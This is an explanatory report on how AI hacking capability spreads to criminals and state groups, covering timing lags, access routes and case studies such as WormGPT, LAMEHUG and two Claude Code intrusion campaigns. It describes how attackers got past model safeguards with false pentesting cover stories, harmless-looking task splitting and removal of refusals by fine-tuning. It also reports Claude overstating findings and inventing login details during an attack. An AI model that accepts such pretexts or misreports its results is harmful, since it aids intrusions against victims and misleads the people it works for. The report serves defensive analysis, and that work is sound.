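# How quickly new frontier cyber capability reaches criminal and state attackers

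## What it means for a capability to reach an attacker

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can help people break into computer systems or defend them. New capabilities of this kind usually appear first in frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, which a few companies build. Criminals and state hackers gain comparable capabilities later, by several routes, and use them later still. In between, defenders have time to fix software and prepare for attacks. How much time they have depends on which events one counts from.

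An attacker's access also depends on how developers release their models. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and block users. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model.

### From one step to a whole intrusion

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a standard list of seven stages for an intrusion. The attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare malicious code that suits it (weaponisation) and get the code there, for example in an email (delivery). They make the code run, through a software flaw or a deceived employee (exploitation), plant something that keeps them inside (installation) and open a channel for sending instructions (command and control). Finally, they do what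 they broke in to do, such as stealing data or encrypting it for ransom (actions on objectives). In a large organisation, the later stages also involve lateral movement, in which the intruders go from the first machine to others until they reach one that matters.

Many intrusions rely on a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about or have not yet fixed. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in its glossary that once the makers issue a fix, the zero-day becomes a known vulnerability and attackers must look for systems that nobody has updated. So a model that can write exploits for known vulnerabilities mostly endangers organisations that install fixes slowly, while one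 that finds zero-days also endangers careful ones.

"Cyber capability" covers everything from drafting a deceptive email to running every stage of an attack unaided. Developers have mostly settled on two warning thresholds within that range, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models. One is significant help to people with little expertise, and the other is an attack that a model carries out from start to finish without human intervention. The first is hard to apply because there is no agreed definition of "significant" and each company uses its own judgement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a shift along the range from assistant to operator. It dates the shift to 2025, when a state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign through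 a commercial coding agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps).

A model can be strong at one stage and weak at the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. During long attacks, systems also lost track of what they had already done, issued irrelevant commands or got stuck on simple errors, problems that had little to do with hacking skill. When the report appeared in February 2026, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory. By July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, while being tested with reduced safeguards. (Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals,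 filters, monitoring and account bans.) The incident showed that the models were capable of such a break-in, but no criminal had access to them.

Attackers have more often asked AI for help with the early stages of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The claim that "attackers now have AI hacking" could refer to either activity, and the date at which it became true would be very different for each.

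### Four dates, two lags and a window

Four dates matter for each capability: when a closed model first shows it, when attackers can get it, when someone first sees attackers using it, and when its use becomes common. The last date is the vaguest because there is no agreed threshold between occasional and common use.

The *preparation window* runs from the first date to the second, and the *adoption lag* from the second to the third. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It matches the preparation window only when an open-weight model is the first way for attackers to get the capability, though people often treat the two as the same.

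An invented example shows how the measurements work. Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks.

| Invented date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Closed model Alder goes on general sale; it solves 40 tasks |
| 1 April | Closed model Birch goes to vetted defenders only; it solves 60 |
| 1 September | Open-weight model Cedar appears; it solves 60 |
| 1 December | Investigators first catch criminals using Cedar for such tasks |
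| 1 June, next year | Incident responders meet such use every week |

Cedar, an open-weight model, matches Birch, so the open-weight lag is five months, from April to September. The preparation window is also five months, because no attacker could use Birch during that time. The adoption lag is three months.

Suppose that Birch had gone on general sale on 1 April, and that by 15 April a criminal had used prompts to get past its refusals. The preparation window would shrink to two weeks, while the open-weight lag would still be five months. Or suppose that on a second test, a simulated company network, Cedar gets only as far as Alder did, which makes the open-weight lag on that test seven months. The five-month and seven-month lags are both correct, because the two tests measure different skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used this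 method of matching scores and comparing release dates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the real lag at four to seven months.

Training costs explain why there should be a window at all. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that the price of reaching any fixed level of performance falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people afford existing levels of performance and lets the biggest spenders reach new ones. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and spread as training gets cheaper, unless a developer publishes its model's weights, which lets others use the model without paying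 to train it.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer" and argues for using it rather than trying to make it permanent. Keeping a fixed capability out of circulation gets harder every year because it needs less and less hardware. In Toner's view, delaying wide release lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation can start sooner. Toner concedes that someone may discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would immediately eliminate the buffer for that capability.

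A window helps only if defenders finish their work inside it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes this as a condition. Selected defenders get a model early and need a time $T_P$ to put protection in place; sophisticated adversaries need a time $T_S$ to find an adequate substitute; public release follows after a fixed period $\tau$. The head start is real only if

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}.$$

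Commey treats both waiting times as random, with constant rates $\mu$ for the defenders and $\lambda_S$ for the adversaries, so that the average waits are $1/\mu$ and $1/\lambda_S$. The probability of success is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need a year on average ($\mu = 1$) and adversaries need slightly more than a year ($\lambda_S = 0.95$, Commey's illustrative value, not an estimate from data), the defenders win about 32% of the time when the developer releases the model publicly after six months. If the developer never releases it publicly, the defenders win only about 51% of the time, because the adversaries keep looking elsewhere.

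### The routes

An attacker's simplest route to a capability is to use an ordinary account and tell the model a false story. Defenders and attackers ask a model for many of the same things, such as finding the flaw in a piece of code, so an attacker can pose as a defender. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a state-sponsored group that told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert examining a router. Giving a model a plausible role is one of the simpler kinds of jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The developer can still see the conversation and close the account.

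Attackers also steal login details for AI services, or buy access from intermediaries who pool accounts and hide their customers' identities. Techzine reported on one operation in which access was resold for 40 to 60 percent below the retail price. The developer still sees the requests but doesn't know who is making them, and a banned attacker loses only an account.

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or filter the use of downloaded copies, or ban their users, because all three require control over the service that runs the model. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the downloaded copy, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse them easily. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Someone who downloads a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Commey points to Kimi K3, an open-weight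 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small-time fraudster doesn't have those, but may be able to rent a hosted copy instead.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has seen distillation campaigns against its own models that involved more than 100 million prompts. A rival company with no plans for an intrusion might run such a campaign to catch up, then release the result as an open-weight model that attackers can use.

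An attacker who stole a model's weights would have the original model, with no lag in performance and no monitoring by the developer. The attacker would need to break into a company that expects such attempts and have enough hardware to run the model.

An attacker needs only one of these routes to work. In Commey's model, the time until an actor gets a capability is the shortest of the times along the separate routes. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, so two routes with an average wait of two years each give a combined average wait of one year. Closing one of them lengthens the average wait only to two years. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single open-weight release can supply every attacker on the same day.

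### Who the attackers are

Low-skilled criminals lack the knowledge to write an exploit or find their way around a network they have entered. A model could supply the code and the explanations. But safeguards also stop these criminals most easily, because they don't know how to get round a refusal and may give up.

Organised criminal groups have skilled members, money and a division of labour, but their skilled members have limited time. A model that does routine work lets the same people attack more targets, and it can do the work of a specialist the group could not recruit. Such groups also sell to others. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on available models and offer the result "as a service", which would make novices more capable, starting from what it called a low base.

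State services have expertise, patience and secure infrastructure, and some can adapt or train models of their own. AI can help them find more zero-days and run more operations at once. In 2025 the NCSC thought that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term.

Real attackers don't always fit these three groups. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone programmer may have plenty of technical skill but little of the rest. Skill may also matter less than expected. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score, and the owner's assessed technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the score. The riskiest users stood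 out by what they asked Claude to do, above all work inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic devised the scoring method and the sample includes only people it caught, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The value of a delay depends on the attacker. In Commey's model, open release of a capability worth $q$ adds $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to the capability an actor could expect to have by time $t$ anyway. For a sophisticated adversary with $\lambda = 0.95$, release adds about 15% of $q$ after two years, because by then the adversary has probably found a substitute. For an opportunist with no other route, $\lambda$ is close to zero and release adds nearly all of $q$. Withholding a model therefore does most to hold back the weakest attackers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company thresholds also concentrate on low-skilled users and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced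 groups, who may be able to do the most damage.

### Gaps in the public record

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies whose models they used, and each company sees only its own service. Guru and colleagues could describe 832 Claude users in detail, but not what those people did with other models. They also included only accounts with enough evidence to classify. The share of these accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise.

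Nobody has a comparable view of how downloaded models are used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers who use them can work entirely offline and outside any oversight. If a criminal group moves from a closed model to an open-weight one, the closed model's developer records a drop in misuse even though the attacks continue.

Disclosure is also slow. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign in September and disclosed it in November. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company had disrupted as far back as December 2025. The first public report of attackers using a capability therefore gives only the latest date they could have started, so an adoption lag calculated from that date will tend to be too long.

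Victims rarely learn whether an intruder used an AI model, or which one. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, which it believed with high confidence had been found and written with help from an AI model. The evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google didn't think its own Gemini had been used and named no other model. Without knowing the model, nobody can say when the capability first appeared or how long it took to reach the criminals. A rise in recorded attacks is also hard to interpret, because it may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

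The companies that publish these accounts also have products to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers, under pressure to pay for ever more expensive training, mix product launches with alarming announcements about their models' dangers. A developer's report of misuse is better evidence when a victim or an outside investigator has confirmed it.

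## Attackers' first uses of chatbots, 2023 to mid-2025

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and for the next two and a half years the leading developers usually put their new models on general sale. Criminals could sign up like anyone else, so defenders had almost no preparation window. Any delay before criminals used the models' skills was adoption lag.

### What buyers of criminal chatbots got

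Some sellers offered chatbots made for crime. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services, the first of them advertised on 12 April 2023. The best known was WormGPT, which went on sale that June as a ChatGPT without restrictions. In July the security company SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive", and alarmed press coverage followed.

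WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. The programmer claimed about 200 paying customers and conceded that, apart from its large dataset, WormGPT was no different from a jailbroken ChatGPT. In August the developers blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, then announced that they were closing the service because of the media attention. Payments continued until 12 September. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 to two of the service's cryptocurrency addresses.

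Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access on payment, but never received it. They obtained nine other services and identified the model behind seven of them. Six used OpenAI's models and one used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that lacked the usual refusals. The sellers had mostly renamed someone else's model, often adding a jailbreak, so buyers got little that OpenAI didn't already offer. The sellers also depended on OpenAI keeping its models available, and three of the services stopped working when it retired two older models on 4 January 2024.

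Price was a poor guide to quality. The researchers sent each service a set of malicious requests and checked how often it returned code that would compile, meaning a computer could at least run it. The rate was 5% for XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month, and 57% for Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

Code that runs may still fail as an attack, so the researchers also asked the chatbots for exploits for two known vulnerabilities in a piece of open-source software and tried the results on a copy of it. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none succeeded. Only five of the 22 contained the right kind of attack, and most of the others printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 programs worked on a training site with deliberately simple flaws, which suggests that the chatbots could reproduce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a real target.

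The chatbots' phishing emails were not especially good either. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine emails, phishing emails from the chatbots and phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. The chatbots tended to demand account details urgently, which many people have learned to distrust. This is better evidence than SlashNext's single email, but it only concerns text, because the researchers had removed sender addresses and links, which often reveal a fake.

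### What happened on the forums

Criminals noticed these shortcomings. The security company Sophos examined four prominent crime forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023. It found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. Many users called the tools overrated, and some accused people selling criminal chatbots of fraud. Unskilled users who wanted malware often couldn't get past the chatbots' refusals or understand the errors in the code they received.

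Little had changed by January 2025, when Sophos followed up with *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. Sophos had counted ten criminal chatbots the first time and found only three new ones. A few people had built AI into tools for sending spam or sifting through stolen data, but Sophos saw no evidence that anyone had used it to develop new exploits or malware. Sophos sells protection against these threats, so it had no commercial reason to play them down.

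The most thorough study comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the archive for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic, read about 3,200 closely and looked through another 20,000.

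Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to discover a new vulnerability. People who could already program saved some time on routine work, much of it for legal jobs and hobbies. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and could already get ready-made attack scripts from forums. They argue that programming never held most cybercrime back, and that moving the money, handling customers and avoiding detection are harder. AI caught on where people already made small profits from huge volumes of automated content: websites filled with text to attract advertising, fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

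Safeguards also hindered attackers more than their reputation suggests. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update a downloaded copy. But those models were slower and much less useful.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. Forum users began using Claude in large numbers in January 2026, overwhelmingly for ordinary programming. The researchers still saw no major disruption of "the 'hacking' side" of cybercrime.

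The researchers studied forums that anyone can join, where neither state hackers nor closed criminal groups discuss their work. They reply that a method that really worked would have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials. That argument is persuasive for anything a seller could market to beginners, but less so for a skilled group, which has every reason to keep a good method to itself. A study of public forums could easily miss people like the few banned Claude users who worked inside networks they had broken into.

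### What state hackers asked for

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft released the first detailed public accounts of state hackers using commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The groups mostly used chatbots for routine office work, such as looking up public information, translating documents, correcting programming errors and writing simple scripts. One Chinese group translated technical papers and read about intelligence agencies. The North Korean group searched for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text it could use in phishing. The Iranian group asked how malware commonly escapes detection. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and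 others call APT28, researched satellite communications and radar imaging.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public, non-AI tools already allowed. This agreed with tests that outside experts had run for the company. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers and reported no particularly novel techniques.

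Google reached much the same view a year later in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which covered the use of its Gemini model by state groups and propaganda operations. The report described the jailbreak attempts as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the state groups came from more than 20 countries and failed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities with Gemini's help. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists their main tasks as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content.

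All three companies had a reason to say that their products gave attackers little help. The forum studies, by researchers with no such incentive, also suggest that chatbots gave ordinary criminals little help. There was no comparable outside check on the companies' claims about state attackers.

The dates are also imprecise. The February 2024 announcement came less than 15 months after ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI didn't say when the five groups had started using its services. They may have signed up within weeks of the launch.

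### Two British forecasts

Britain's NCSC tried to predict what would come next, using a fixed scale on which each term stands for a range of probabilities: "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, "unlikely" 25 to 35%, and "remote chance" no more than 5%.

The NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected the benefit to differ by attacker and by stage of attack, and rated it on a four-level scale, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

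| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that supply states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
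| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC thought more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025 and highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. It saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough malware to train a model that could write undetectable versions. It thought it almost certain that skilled criminal groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

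The NCSC's second forecast, of 7 May 2025, covered the period to 2027. It judged that attackers outside the most capable states would almost certainly concentrate on using or adapting ready-made models, both commercial and open-weight. It also judged it highly likely that AI would improve the discovery and use of zero-days by skilled attackers able to fine-tune a model or build a national one dedicated to finding vulnerabilities. The NCSC reserved only the *full* use of AI for highly capable states, which leaves open the possibility that others could build less capable offensive models. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* went further, reporting that only highly capable states would have the resources to build offensive models.

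The NCSC also judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack, which had already shrunk to days. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. In the same document, it warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The first forecast did well on timing, since neither Google nor Sophos had found evidence of advanced uses when they reported in January 2025. It seems to have overestimated how much beginners would gain in malware and exploits, because Hughes and colleagues found that beginners mostly did better with old scripts. It may have underestimated the gains for organised criminals, for whom it predicted minimal help with such tools. Most of the banned Claude users had been developing them, although this doesn't show how much Claude helped.

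The NCSC's prediction about full automation came into doubt sooner, when Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign four months after the NCSC made it. But people usually remained involved in attacks in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed that July, weakened the technical case for the prediction but didn't refute the prediction itself, because no attacker was involved.

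### LAMEHUG and an early measure of the lag

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a phishing campaign against government bodies. The emails came from a hijacked account, posed as messages from a ministry official and carried a malicious program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The program collected basic information about the infected computer, searched common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), an English notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, links the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, the group that OpenAI had caught reading about satellites.

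People typed questions into a chatbot in the 2024 cases, whereas the LAMEHUG malware contacted a model by itself during the attack. It sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and received commands to carry them out, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, calls it the first known malware to build AI into an attack in this way.

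The method was more impressive than the effect, since malware has long collected system information and copied documents, and a programmer could have written the commands in advance. Generating them afresh might make the malware harder to recognise, but there is no public evidence that it did.

By November 2025, Google had revised its January view. It reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster and had begun to deploy new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, called this a new phase.

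In November 2024, Alibaba released the Qwen model that LAMEHUG uses. CERT-UA found the malware about eight months later, so the adoption lag for this model was at most about eight months. It may have been shorter, since APT28 may have started using the model before the malware was found.

The delay is much longer if measured from when the capability became available instead. APT28 was already getting help with scripts from OpenAI's models by February 2024, at least 17 months before LAMEHUG was discovered, and LAMEHUG's commands were simple. The eight months therefore show that a state group was willing to use a fairly recent open-weight model in an operation, but not how quickly it would adopt a model that could do something new.

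The case is also some evidence against the idea that the most capable states would differ from other attackers by building their own AI. APT28 used a free model made by a foreign company, and LAMEHUG sent its requests to a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut it off. Russia may have better models that it keeps for other work, but an investigator would be much less likely to find those.

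## Extortion and espionage run through Claude Code in 2025

LAMEHUG's model supplied only a few simple commands. In two operations that Anthropic disclosed later in 2025, the attackers had Claude Code do much of the breaking in. Claude Code is a programming agent in which a Claude model writes code, runs it and acts on the results. One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, was a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it. The other, GTG-1002, was a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state.

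Almost all the public evidence about both operations comes from Anthropic, which could see only the attackers' use of Claude.

### The data extortion operation

The attacker GTG-2002 targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The attacker copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them as ordinary ransomware does.

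The attacker used Claude Code at every stage. It scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to connect to work networks remotely, and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Once the attacker was inside a network, Claude Code identified the most important machines, collected login details and advised in real time on how to reach further systems. It disguised an existing tool from antivirus software, suggested other disguises when the first ones failed, and wrote new code to do the tool's job. It then copied and sorted the victims' data, which included bank details, patients' records and export-controlled documents.

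Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set a ransom for each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Each note included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry, and a deadline of two or three days. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from a victim, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals or blackmailing the people whose details were in the data.

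The attacker trusted Claude to set the ransoms, but outsiders can't judge whether it set them well, because Anthropic published only simulated versions of the notes and plans and didn't disclose whether anyone paid.

The attacker, GTG-2002, chose the crime and the general method. A file of standing instructions gave Claude detailed ways of attacking a network, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story that the attacker was testing networks under official support contracts. Anthropic later wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its November report on GTG-1002, that GTG-2002 had begun its intrusions through remote-access connections that were already compromised.

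Anthropic changed its account of who was in charge of the operation it reported in August. At first, it stressed that the attacker had let Claude make both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). In November, when it had a more automated case to compare, Anthropic emphasized the human role, writing that people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true, since an agent can work on every stage while a person directs it.

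### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group that had targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December that most of the attempts failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the successful intrusions reached government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country. Anthropic has not named any of the victims in these accounts.

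The attackers had built an agent framework, software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. After an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Claude's memory of a job could last for days, so an operator could stop and resume without reconstructing what had happened.

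People approved the main steps, as Anthropic's account of each stage shows:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Built the framework and chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested exploits for the weaknesses it had found | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
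| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Reviewed the details and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed their access to other teams |

In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes to find a weakness, write an exploit and use it. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes to copy and analyse a database.

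The attackers mostly used open-source network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases that security professionals use to test their own systems. They connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic found little custom malware, and the attackers' own programming went into making the tools work together.

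Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing a client's defences, much as GTG-2002 had done. Splitting the work into small jobs also helped them avoid refusals, because each job looked harmless on its own. According to Graham, the group also spread the work over many accounts and used a private network to hide where its requests came from.

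Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. People had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how large an obstacle it was.

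Graham testified that Anthropic caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. An automated system flagged the activity and people then investigated. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, and Graham replied that the attackers had hidden the origin of their requests, divided up the work and used a false story. Banning the accounts couldn't recover data that the attackers had already copied or remove other teams from networks they had been let into.

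### What the 80 to 90% figure counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Most coverage of the campaign repeated the estimate, often as a measure of how autonomous the attack was, although it isn't entirely clear what the estimate measures.

Graham gave two more versions of the figure in his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He wrote that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, but in his spoken statement he said it automated 80 to 90% of the work that had previously required people. A share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of effort, because a two-minute approval and a four-hour search may each count as one task. The 80 to 90% figure is probably not a share of time either. In the two examples with published times, the person's share was at most 14% (ten minutes,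 against one hour of Claude's work) and may have been under 1% (two minutes, against four hours).

Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that software sent the requests, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because a script can send requests just as fast after a person has decided everything in advance. The conversations would be better evidence of that, but Anthropic did not publish them or its method of counting.

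Anthropic's shorter summary, published with the report on 13 November 2025, overstated the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected the error the next day, but more than a month later Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* still used the wrong figure to argue that human defenders were too slow to respond.

The estimate also seems to leave out the time skilled people spent building the framework. Klein had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button", according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*. But CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as saying, "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework."

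This omission matters less the more often the attackers can reuse the framework. If building it took 300 hours, that adds ten hours of human work per target over 30 targets, but only six minutes over 3,000. Counting the preparation makes GTG-1002's campaign look much less automated, but the same preparation could support a later campaign with little extra work.

Critics wanted to know what Claude had added. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wrote that nobody could yet tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, which the attackers could have done with standard tools, or how often people had stepped in. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought the campaign showed hackers handing large parts of their work to AI while people still coordinated key parts of it, as The Star's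 *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports.

Klein largely agreed about the human role. He told CyberScoop that the operation was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen but was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". For instance, Claude listed what it had found at a target, then waited for a person to review the list before continuing. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Graham gave Congress the same estimate and called it preliminary. The estimate describes the labour saved more clearly than the percentage does, but it doesn't confirm the percentage, because both come from the same Anthropic records.

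Anthropic also estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". This probably means four to six for each target the attackers pursued to the end, because Anthropic's full report describes operators starting campaigns by specifying a target. Lee took it to mean four to six in the whole operation, which would make the attack far more autonomous.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the campaign "partially autonomous", which fits these details better than Anthropic's claim of an attack "without substantial human intervention". The campaign was also compatible with the NCSC's forecast that advanced attacks would still need skilled people. Such people built the framework, approved the attacks and checked the results, though each could now do more than before.

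### Missing indicators and the case against China

Security companies that report on an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems, such as internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files. Anthropic's November report included no indicators and did not name any of the open-source tools.

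The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a post by a specialist who uses the name djnn, complaining that hardly any of the report was verifiable. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, as a result, organisations couldn't find out whether they had been victims too.

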